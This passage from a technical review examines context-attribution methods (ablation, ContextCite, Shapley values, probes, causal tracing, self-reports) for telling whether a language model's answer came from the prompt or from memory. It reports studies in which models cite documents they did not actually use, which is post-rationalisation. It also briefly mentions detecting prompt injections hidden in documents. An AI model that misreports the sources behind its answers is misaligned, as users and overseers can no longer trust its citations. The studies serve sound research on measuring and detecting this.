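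The paired documents in *Encode Once, Answer Many* offer a stricter test. Two copies of a passage are identical except for one fact, which has a different made-up value in each. The system learns each copy separately and answers the same question both times. This also works for ordinary fine-tuning. If one model learns that an invented converter has 12 bits, a second copy of the model learns 14, and each gives the figure it was taught, the difference must come from what they learned, because tendencies in guessing and answering style affect both models alike.

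By controlling training, a researcher can build real versions of models A and B from the earlier example. The researcher would teach one copy of a base model all 60 facts and another copy only 20, then give both the same prompt. If closed-book questions confirm that the teaching worked, there is little doubt about what each model knows. The experiment doesn't show whether A recalled or copied the 40 facts that the prompt also states, and facts added by fine-tuning may behave differently from facts that appeared many times in the original training data. But any method for measuring knowledge should at least distinguish A from B.

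## Measuring what the context changes when the model already knows the fact

Context ablation means removing part of the context and measuring how the answer changes. Unlike a counterfactual edit, it adds nothing false to the prompt, so the model doesn't have to choose between two values. The evaluator usually keeps the original answer and measures how likely the model is to write it with and without a passage. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use the drop in log-probability, a form of contributive attribution:

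score = log P(answer given the full context) − log P(answer given the context without the passage)

A language model assigns a probability to each token in turn, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. To score a single statement, the evaluator multiplies only the probabilities of that statement's tokens, given the prompt and the earlier part of the answer.

### A known fact and an unknown one

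Suppose a retrieved document gives a converter's resolution as 12 bits, and the user's message doesn't mention it. Two models each write "12-bit" with probability 0.95. The evaluator then removes the document. Logarithms in this example are natural.

| Model | With the document | Without it | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned the fact | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.94 |
| Knows the fact | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

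The document supports both answers equally well, but its score is about 140 times lower for the model that already knows the fact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this behaviour potentially unintuitive.

A document about an unrelated power supply would also score near zero, so the score alone doesn't show whether a passage is irrelevant or repeats a fact the model can already supply. The probability that remains after the evaluator removes all the relevant text is more informative. At a probability of 0.93, the model can evidently supply the fact without that text, so removing it works as a closed-book test within the original task.

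A near-zero score is weak evidence of recall, because the model may still have copied the fact when the document was in the prompt. When memory and a passage could both supply an answer, the classifier that Brink and colleagues trained usually attributed the answer to the passage.

Repetition within the answer can also hide the effect of a passage. If the overview of a project description says "12-bit" and the summary repeats it, the model can copy the second mention from the first. Removing the document will then hardly affect the second mention, even if the model never learned the fact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give a similar example of an answer that says a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The evaluator should test the first mention, or remove any earlier ones along with the document.

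### A second copy in the prompt

Suppose the user's message also specifies 12 bits. If the evaluator removes only the document, the model can still read the resolution in the message, and the probability may again fall only from 0.95 to 0.93. The document would then score 0.02 even for the model that never learned the fact. In the tally, 12 claims appear in both the context and the user input, so the evaluator would learn little about them by removing either text alone.

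ContextCite removes text from the context but leaves the user's query in place. To apply it to a project brief, the evaluator would also have to treat the user's factual statements as removable.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured the effect of repeated facts in long documents with text, tables and charts. They covered the marked location of a fact with a grey box and asked four models the same question again. When the fact also appeared elsewhere in the input, 76 to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every copy they had found, only 20 to 53% did. For 41 to 56% of the correct answers, the model was still right after one location was covered but wrong after all of them were.

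Correct answers after full masking did not necessarily come from memory, because some facts remained visible in a figure or a logo. Yuan and colleagues found the same problem with facts that supposedly appeared in only one place. GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 19 of these questions correctly after masking, and in 14 of those cases the fact was still somewhere in the input.

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient to produce it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) explains why tests that remove one cause at a time systematically miss such causes. The problem is easier to handle when both copies of a fact are in the prompt, because the evaluator can remove both. Deleting text can't remove a copy stored in the model's weights.

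### Averaging over many removals

ContextCite varies which parts of the context are present, in four steps:

1. Split the context into parts, usually sentences.
2. Make many versions of the context, keeping or dropping each sentence at random with equal probability.
3. Measure the probability of the original answer with each version, and convert it to log-odds, log[p / (1 − p)], which have no upper or lower limit.
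4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present. Each sentence's weight in this model is its score.

The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and this keeps the number of runs small. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored 98 sentences with 32 random versions, whereas removing one sentence at a time would take 98 runs. The number of versions needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only logarithmically with the total number of sentences. With 32 extra runs, attribution still takes about 32 times as much compute as the original answer.

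A linear model assumes that the effects of sentences add up. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this to fail when many sentences contain the same information, because the answer may not change until all of them are removed. They suggest holding out a few of the random versions to check the fitted model's predictions.

The Shapley value, from game theory, is another way to divide the credit. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, define it as a weighted average of the difference a part makes when added to every possible subset of the others. An equivalent procedure is to add the parts one by one in every possible order:

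Shapley value of a part = average, over all orders, of (value after adding the part − value before adding it)

In the example with two copies, the value is the log-probability of "12-bit". Suppose the model that never learned the fact assigns "12-bit" a probability of 0.05 with neither copy, 0.93 with one and 0.95 with both. The first copy added raises the log-probability by 2.92 and the second by 0.02. Each copy comes first in half of the orders, so each scores 1.47. Removing one copy at a time would give each a score of only 0.02.

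The two Shapley values add up to 2.94, the full effect of the prompt. For the model that knows the fact, the probability is already 0.93 with neither copy, which leaves a total of only 0.02 to divide between them. Averaging can reveal copies that mask each other in the prompt, but it can't reveal a passage that the model's memory masks, because every order of adding the copies starts from a model that still has its memory.

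ContextCite also divides credit between copies of a fact. When Yuan and colleagues applied it to a text model, the marked location of a fact with copies scored about a third of what it would have scored as the only location. All the copies together scored about as much as a single location normally does. An evaluator looking for the highest-scoring passage could easily overlook a fact that appears three times.

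Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical because they depend on every subset of the passages, and five passages have 32 subsets while 20 have more than a million. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calculates them only for small numbers of documents. Kernel SHAP approximates them by fitting a linear model, much as ContextCite does, but gives some subsets more weight. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, equal weights were better at finding the sentences whose removal lowered the answer's probability most.

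TokenShapley avoids rerunning the model by using its internal representations. For each word of the answer, it finds the places in the context whose preceding text has the most similar representation, and these places "vote" for the word that follows them. A context word gets credit if it helps the vote produce the word in the answer. This makes exact Shapley values practical to compute, but the scores measure a context word's effect on the vote, not on the probability the model assigned.

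*AttriBoT* (2024) uses the simpler method of leaving out one part of the context at a time, and speeds it up by reusing earlier calculations, testing groups of passages first, or substituting a smaller model. Using a smaller model could be risky here because it may not have learned a fact that the original model has, and the passage would then get a high score that doesn't apply to the original.

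### The same models before and after training

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, by Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, tests these methods on three open-weight models. The researchers fine-tuned each model on a collection of cybersecurity documents so that they could compare it before and after it learned the material. Closed-book accuracy rose sharply for the two models they checked.

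Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Each comes with six passages, three from the documents used for fine-tuning and three from documents left out of it. GPT-4o chose the passages from search results by rating their relevance to the question. It then joined them into one continuous text, with markers where each passage began.

The researchers ran ContextCite, TokenShapley, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which searches long contexts by repeatedly splitting them in half. For each question, they compared each method's ranking of the six passages before and after fine-tuning. They measured similarity with rank-biased overlap, which gives most weight to the top of the ranking and equals 1 when two rankings are identical.

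| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

These values are low. With the researchers' setting, two random orderings of six passages would overlap by about 0.3 on average, so the weakest results are close to chance.

The scores also moved in the direction expected from the converter example. After fine-tuning, the three methods based on the answer's probability generally gave passages lower scores, while TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly.

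Some of the disagreement between rankings may be unrelated to what the model knows. Yuan and colleagues found that ContextCite's rankings were only moderately stable when they changed the number of random versions from 64 to 128 on the same model. Running each method twice on an unchanged model would show how much of the disagreement is noise, and running it again after fine-tuning on unrelated documents would show how much training alone changes the rankings.

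The passages also overlapped. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3 32B's accuracy improved as much with only TracLLM's three highest-ranked passages as with all six. Removing those three lost only 44% of the improvement, so the other three could supply much of the same help. If several passages are nearly interchangeable, a small change in their scores can reorder them.

The second test was whether the scores could reveal which passages came from the fine-tuning documents. Trinh and colleagues used only questions that a model answered correctly without context after fine-tuning but not before. They used the scores to label each passage as context or memory, reasoning that if removing a relevant passage has little effect, it must repeat something in the weights. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counted as context if it had at least one-sixth of the total positive score, and as memory otherwise.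 For ContextCite and TracLLM, the rule also depended on how well the model could produce the answer without any context.

Each group had half of the passages, so random labels would be right 50% of the time. The best result was 52%, for TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B. Moving the cut-off didn't help, because the scores of the two groups overlapped almost completely on both 8B models.

However, even a correct ablation score might give a near-chance result on these questions, because the fine-tuned model could already answer them without any passages. Removing a passage should therefore matter little, whether or not it came from the training documents. The labels record where each passage came from, whereas ablation measures its effect on the answer. The experiment does show that an evaluator can't use these scores to work out what a model learned in training.

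Fine-tuning is also an imperfect stand-in for pretraining, the original training on a large body of text. The researchers used it because developers of open-weight models rarely publish their pretraining data. They trained their models for three passes over a narrow set of documents, while a fact learned in pretraining may have appeared in many wordings and settings. The models may also have seen some of the "unseen" passages in pretraining, which would make the two groups less distinct. The questions are multiple choice, so the results may not carry over to long project descriptions.

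### What a near-zero score gets right

Trinh and colleagues argue that a good method should rank passages the same way after the model learns their contents, because the passages still support the answer. They worry about systems that discard low-scoring passages. A user who wants to check "12-bit" needs the datasheet even if the model could have written the figure without it.

But ablation is meant to measure a document's effect on the answer. In the converter example, 0.02 measures that effect correctly, and the score should fall once the model has learned the fact. To find evidence for the user, the system should keep the passages that entail the claim.

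Yuan and colleagues defend masking on similar grounds. Masking one location tests whether the answer depends on that location, and masking every copy tests whether the answer depends on the fact being in the input. Neither test shows which copy the model read.

For some purposes, the context's effect on the answer is what matters. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to look for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to change a model's response. The hidden instruction received the highest score in more than 95% of cases. A RAG builder could likewise use ablation to find out whether an expensive document collection changes the system's answers, but someone fine-tuning a model still needs a closed-book test.

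### Citations to documents the model did not use

Many RAG systems add citations to their answers, and readers may assume these show where each statement came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and helped cause the model to make it. They use the term post-rationalisation for cases where a model answers from memory and then cites a document that agrees.

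The researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG, on questions that people had typed into a search engine. The model answered each question from five retrieved passages and cited them. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from the answer, typically two to four words, and appended it to a different document. They ran the model again and checked whether it now cited that document for the phrase. The model shouldn't cite a document for a few words without factual context, so they took a new citation as a sign of shallow word matching.

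| Document that received the phrase | Cited in the second run |
|---|---|
| Relevant, but not cited before | 57% |
| Already cited for something else | 55% |
| Chosen at random | 12% |

According to the paper's summary, up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness. That figure is the rate at which the model cited altered documents in the most successful version of the test, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The rates appear to include only runs in which the original phrase reappeared, since the 12% is 116 out of 936 cases and the researchers had altered 1,344. The test also doesn't show that the answers came from memory, because the model could have taken the fact from the right document and then cited the wrong one.

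In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and added a comparison without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan appended four words of that answer to a Batman cartoon's plot summary, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary. Across four datasets, planting words in a relevant but uncited passage moved the citation in 2.9% to 14.8% of cases.

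The comparison mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for something else. Without planting, the model cited these 100% of the time, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected passages that it cited. The rate after planting was 79 to 90%, so it is not evidence that planting caused the citations. Counting only citations attached to the planted claim avoids this problem, and Wallat and colleagues describe their test in those terms.

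The comparison doesn't explain the gap between 57% and 14.8%, since the rate without planting was essentially zero for relevant but uncited passages. The models and citation rules differed. Command R+ could cite several documents for one phrase, so it could add the altered document without dropping the right one. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence.

Citing may be partly separate from answering. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) found that whether Llama 3.1 8B gave a citation depended heavily on the same name appearing in both the question and the document.

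Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether models cite documents for facts they recall. They made counterfactual edits to the retrieved passages, usually to dates, and counted a claim as coming from memory if the model kept the original value. Across six models, this happened for 1.2 to 15.7% of the classifiable claims. The four larger models attached a citation to 89 to 100% of these claims, even though the passages now gave a different value. Larger edits again made models keep the original value more often. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from 4.6% when the dates moved by a few years to 16.3% when they moved by more than a century.

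Abbas and colleagues then tried to identify the remembered claims without editing anything. Leaving out one passage at a time only weakly separated them from copied claims, scoring 0.54 to 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing the model's probabilities for the disputed word with and without the whole context did better, averaging 0.79. But much of that signal came from the probabilities without context, and they concluded that the detector measured what the model knew instead of what it used.

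Even a detector that scores 0.79 would raise many false alarms, because remembered claims are rare in these tests. Suppose 8 of 100 claims came from memory, and a detector of about this quality catches 70% of them but wrongly flags 25% of the rest. It would flag about 29 claims, only 5 or 6 of them from memory.

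## Looking for the source in internal states and in the model's own report

Deleting or editing text in the prompt shows how a model's output changes, but not how the model produced it. Researchers who have the model's weights can also record its internal calculations while it writes "12-bit" and look for signs that it is copying from the prompt or recalling from training.

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer every token has a hidden state, a vector of several thousand numbers. An attention step adds information from earlier tokens to this vector, and a feed-forward step, usually called an MLP, then transforms the vector on its own. The model predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state at the final layer.

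A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a hidden state. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability:

probability of "memory" = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b to examples whose source they know. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information related to the source, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes.

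### Causal tracing

Causal tracing makes such a change in three runs. Suppose the text is "The Space Needle is located in the city of". In the first run, the model predicts "Seattle" as usual. In the second, the researcher corrupts the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the probability of "Seattle" falls. The third run repeats the second but restores one internal state from the first:

indirect effect = P("Seattle" with one state restored) − P("Seattle" in the corrupted run)

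A large effect means the restored state helped produce the answer. When the prompt contains no document, the effect is large for the MLPs at the subject's last token (here "Needle"), which researchers take as a sign that the model is retrieving a stored fact.

Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, measured this effect when the prompt also contains a document. GPT-4 wrote a short passage for each question, with the answer stated once near the beginning. In Llama 2 7B, the average effect fell from 0.2 without a passage to 0.0375 with one, based on 50 examples. The model seemed to be taking the answer from the passage instead of recalling it.

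The comparison is uneven, however, because Wadhwa and colleagues corrupted both the passage and the subject in the runs with a passage, but only the subject in the runs without one. Restoring a single state may have less effect when much more of the input is corrupted, regardless of where the answer comes from. Adding an unrelated passage of the same length to the runs without one, and corrupting it too, would make the comparison fairer.

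The size of the drop is also uncertain. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024), a short paper by the same team, reports a drop of about 10-fold for Llama 2 and 35-fold for the smaller Phi-2. The first paper reported a drop of about fivefold for Llama 2.

Ghosh and colleagues also blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the subject of the question. This lowered the answer's probability by less than 5% when the prompt included a passage, and by 20% in Llama 2 and 25% in Phi-2 when it didn't. This agrees with the tracing result, but both results are averages over many questions, so they can't show where the model got "12-bit" in a particular project description.

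### Probes trained on one source at a time

A probe can label individual answers if it has reliable examples to learn from. Brink and colleagues built AttriWiki to supply them. They tested which names a model could recall, then removed each known name from its Wikipedia passage so that the model had to produce it from memory. They left each unknown name in its passage so that the model had to copy it, and removed some other name instead, because otherwise a probe could have learned to recognise passages with a deletion.

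They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, recording hidden states at the first generated token and at the last token of the name. The best probes reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 0.96. Classifiers that used only the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording contained some useful information, but far less than the hidden states. A probe that combined several layers did better than one using only the last layer. Replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network added only about one point.

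Brink and colleagues then applied the linear probe to questions from two other datasets, SQuAD and WebQuestions, without retraining it.

| Test | Possible source of the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, facts the model did not know | Passage | 92 to 99.6% labelled as context |
| WebQuestions, no passage | Memory | 95.5 to 99.6% labelled as memory |
| Known facts with an unrelated passage | Memory | 92% labelled as memory |
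| Unrelated passage that contains the answer's words | Memory, or the stray words | 72% correct |
| Known facts with a relevant passage | Both | 87.1% labelled as context |

A probe that only detected whether the prompt contained a passage would do perfectly on the first two tests. The third test rules out this explanation. The fourth is more worrying, because any fact in the tally that is stated in both the prompt and the reference also has its wording in the prompt. The small neural network did even worse on this test, at 54% accuracy.

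No one knows the right labels for the last test. If the model copied 87.1% of those answers, the probe was accurate. But the probe may have learned to detect whether a relevant passage states the answer, rather than whether the model used that passage. In AttriWiki, a relevant passage stated the answer in every context example and in no memory example, so either kind of probe would score equally well. The two differ only when the answer is available from both the passage and the model's memory, which is the case the evaluator cares about. The earlier estimate that the model copied about 26 of the 30 recalled facts therefore depends on the untested assumption that the probe detects use.

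Some indirect evidence supports the probe's labels. Brink and colleagues found that errors were up to about 70% more common when the probe's label was "context" but the passage was irrelevant, and about 30% more common when the label was "memory" but the model had not learned the fact. One would expect this if the model had relied on the wrong source. However, low confidence in an answer might also come with unusual hidden states and more errors, whichever source the model used.

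Electronics could be a hard subject for these probes. On a set of questions where the prompt contradicted the model's memory, the probe did well on geography but scored only 0.37 to 0.63 on facts about companies and their products, which AttriWiki barely covers. The method also needs a clear name or phrase to examine. "12-bit" would probably work, but a claim that a design is modular might be spread over a whole paragraph.

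### Information that the model may not use

Even a perfect probe may detect information that has little effect on the answer. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tested this by varying how authoritative a false statement sounded. They told the model in one prompt that the grass was definitely purple, and in another that this was an unverified rumour. Qwen2.5 7B followed the confident version 90% of the time and the rumour 14% of the time.

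At each layer, they computed the average difference between the hidden states for confident and doubtful prompts. This difference is a direction in hidden-state space, and a state's position along it indicates how authoritative the statement sounded. They used prompts in which the statement agreed with the model's memory, so the direction didn't simply encode conflict between the two.

They then exchanged the positions of paired confident and doubtful prompts at eight layers and left the rest of each hidden state unchanged. This made confident prompts less persuasive and doubtful ones more persuasive. Shih and colleagues report that it closed 30 to 68% of the gap in three models, but their formula adds the effects of the two exchanges, so a complete reversal would count as 200%. On average, each exchange closed 15 to 34% of the gap. Exchanges along random directions had almost no effect,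 so the models were evidently using some of this information.

A second experiment used facts about states and countries. A direction learned from one set separated confident from doubtful prompts in the other with an AUC of 0.995 to 1, where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen confident prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen doubtful one. Yet changing the hidden states along that direction had an effect of at most 0.038 on source choice. The researchers changed only one layer at a time, so changing several together might have had a larger effect.

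Although the direction in these experiments represents authority and AttriWiki's probes are meant to detect the source of an answer, the same check would be useful for AttriWiki. If moving a hidden state along the probe's direction makes the model switch between copying and recall, the probe is at least measuring something that affects the choice. If nothing changes, the probe may still be a good indicator of the source, but it doesn't capture the mechanism.

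### Comparing hidden states with and without a document

Computational Reality Monitoring (CRM) takes its name from psychological research on how people tell memories of real events from imagined ones. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, run a model once with a document and once without it, then measure how far the hidden state moves at each layer:

shift at a layer = (hidden state with document − hidden state without it) · v

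The direction v is the one along which these differences vary most. A classifier uses the shifts from 10 to 23 layers to predict whether the document was in the model's training data.

In tests on nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, CRM had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.95. Methods based on the probability the model assigns to the document's text scored only 0.55 to 0.60, but they don't use hidden states, so the comparison isn't like for like. A classifier that Yu and colleagues trained on the final-layer hidden state of the document alone scored 0.72 to 0.83. CRM scored higher than this classifier on seven models and lower on both versions of Llama, so running the model twice helped in most cases, though the gain was smaller than in the first comparison.

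The labels are also doubtful. The "seen" passages came from Wikipedia before March 2017 and the "unseen" ones from after February 2018. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their training data could easily include many of the later passages. CRM may be detecting the age of the text or of the events it describes. Yu and colleagues repeated the test with seen and unseen passages on similar topics, and the AUC changed by no more than 0.06, but this did not control for date.

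CRM had an AUC of 0.84 to 0.97 on a collection of books but failed on the MIMIR dataset, with an AUC of 0.49 to 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to MIMIR's seen and unseen documents coming from different collections. This explanation is not very convincing, since a difference in origin should normally make two groups easier to tell apart.

The cybersecurity models from *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* would allow a better test, because there are versions from before and after fine-tuning on known documents. If CRM detects exposure to a document, its AUC should be near 0.5 on the original model and rise after fine-tuning. If the AUC is already high on the original model, CRM must be detecting some other difference between the two sets of documents.

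Even a perfect score would not show where an answer came from. Yu and colleagues point out that a model can answer by reading a document even if it saw that document in training, and that it can recall a fact in an unfamiliar document because it learned the fact elsewhere.

In the study's causal test, adding noise to certain layers lowered CRM's AUC by 0.02 to 0.41, so those layers carry information that the classifier needs. The test did not measure the effect on the model's answer. To show that the layers affect the choice between memory and context, the researchers would have to check whether the noise changed which source the model followed.

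### Asking the model

The simplest way to find out where a model's answer came from is to ask the model. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied how models produce such reports. They gave four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters a one-sentence document and a simple question, such as what the capital of France is. After each model answered, they asked it whether the answer came from the document ("context") or its own knowledge ("knowledge").

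After the model answered and before it gave its report, Afendulev and colleagues could change what it had available. As a model processes text, it stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each token at each layer in a key-value cache, and later tokens draw on these vectors through attention. The cached vectors for the question and answer depend on the document that came before them, even when the words are identical. The researchers could therefore replace the cached document, or the cached question and answer, without changing what the model had written.

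| Change made after the answer | Reports that changed |
|---|---|
| Delete a false document the model had followed | 0% |
| Replace that document with an irrelevant one | 0% |
| Replace an irrelevant document with one that states the answer | 0% |
| Insert the question-and-answer cache from a run that reported the other source | 100% |
| Insert the question-and-answer cache from a run of the same type | 0% |

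The results were the same for all four models. With longer Wikipedia paragraphs, 98 to 100% of the reports stayed the same after a change to the document, and 97 to 100% followed a transplanted cache. The reports evidently depended on something left over from producing the answer, since the models did not check the document again when asked for the source.

This is encouraging, because a report based only on the document would be no better than TriFEX's matching. But the leftover information may record only that the document stated the answer. A cache containing that record would produce every result in the table, even if the model had recalled "Paris" from memory. Afendulev and colleagues say that their experiments do not distinguish between evidence being available to the model and the model using it.

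They tried to separate the document's availability from its use by keeping a false document fixed and instructing the model to prefer either the document or its own knowledge. The document was equally available in both versions, so a difference between the caches might reflect use. Moving the cached answer along that difference changed 72% of "context" reports to "knowledge" in OLMo 3 7B and all of them in Qwen3 8B. But the two instructions also led to different answers, such as "Tokyo" and "Paris", so the difference may partly encode the answer itself. Moving the cached answer in the opposite direction worked much less well, and in Qwen it produced "context" reports in no more than 2.5% of cases.

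Another experiment links the reports more closely to the choice of source. The researchers found a direction that separated runs with a supporting document from runs with an irrelevant one, and moved the cached values along it while the model was answering. When the document was false, this made OLMo switch from the document's answer to its own in 71% of cases and Qwen in 51%. Moving the values the opposite way made OLMo and Qwen switch from their own answer to the document's in 85% and 73% of cases, respectively. Random changes of the same size caused switches in at most 4% of cases in three of the four conditions and 24% in the other. The same internal information therefore affects both the choice of source and the later report, at least when the sources disagree.

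None of this measures how accurate the reports are, and Afendulev and colleagues do not claim the reports are accurate. They kept only runs in which the model gave the expected answer and the expected report. When a document correctly said that Paris was the capital of France, they expected the model to report "context", although they had checked that it also knew the fact. They would therefore have excluded a run in which the model recalled "Paris" and truthfully reported "knowledge".

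Self-reports are also far from practical for project descriptions. The experiments tested one answer at a time, with a single wording of the source question. A description with 100 claims would need a report for each claim, and the model would have to match each report to the right part of a long answer.

### Validating a detector when both sources are available

When the prompt and the model's memory both contain a fact, deleting or editing the fact cannot supply the correct label. Yu and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence for validating CRM: experiments that force the model to use one source, interventions on its internal states, and human judgments of source reliance. Human judgments seem the least useful, since a person who reads the prompt and the answer has no more information about the source than a claim-matching judge has.

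Forced examples would be more useful if the prompt always contained the fact. A researcher could take the two copies of a model described earlier, one taught all 60 facts and the other only 20, and give both the same prompt. When the second copy correctly states one of the 40 facts it was never taught, it almost certainly copied that fact from the prompt. For the first copy, the researcher could block attention to every place where the prompt states or implies the fact, so that the model could state it only from memory. A probe that detects whether the prompt contains the fact would label both examples as context, while one that detects whether the model used the prompt should tell them apart.

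The probe could still succeed by detecting the block or by detecting that the model knows the fact. The researcher could control for the block by also blocking an unrelated sentence in the second copy's prompt. To control for the model's knowledge, the test should include ordinary runs in which the first copy repeats an edited value from the prompt, so that the model knows the original fact but has copied its answer. These runs bring conflict between the prompt and the model's knowledge back into the test, but only as one check among several.

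The probe should also make correct predictions about ordinary prompts. In the earlier example of editing known facts, the answer followed the edit in 24 cases and kept the original value in 4. Suppose that, before any editing, a probe labels 4 of these 28 facts as recalled. Random labels would include, on average, fewer than one of the 4 facts that kept their original value, and would include three or more only about 0.5% of the time.

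A probe that measures only the model's confidence could make the same predictions, because edits change a model's answers less when it is confident. The detector Abbas and colleagues built has a similar weakness. A useful probe would have to predict the results of edits better than the model's closed-book confidence does. Even then, its predictions would cover only cases where the sources disagree.

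Some answers may have no single source. Brink and colleagues describe research from 2025 in which signals from context and from memory passed through largely separate attention circuits and were present at the same time. If both signals raise the probability of "12-bit", choosing one of two labels hides that both contributed. A validated method might have to estimate how much each one contributed. A probe's 87% probability of "context" measures the classifier's confidence in that label, not the share of the answer that the passage supplied.

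All these experiments need access to a model's internal states, and they used models with between 2.7 and 32 billion parameters. Someone using a closed model through an online service can ask it for a self-report but can't repeat the cache experiments or fit a probe.

Access is less of a problem for the electronics models, which are based on Qwen2.5 7B, one of the models in the AttriWiki study. Adding that model to the study took $2.33 in GPT-4o mini fees and at most about 10 hours on one graphics processor. A probe for project descriptions would take more than that, because it would need new examples from electronics, and each fine-tuned version would need its own probe.
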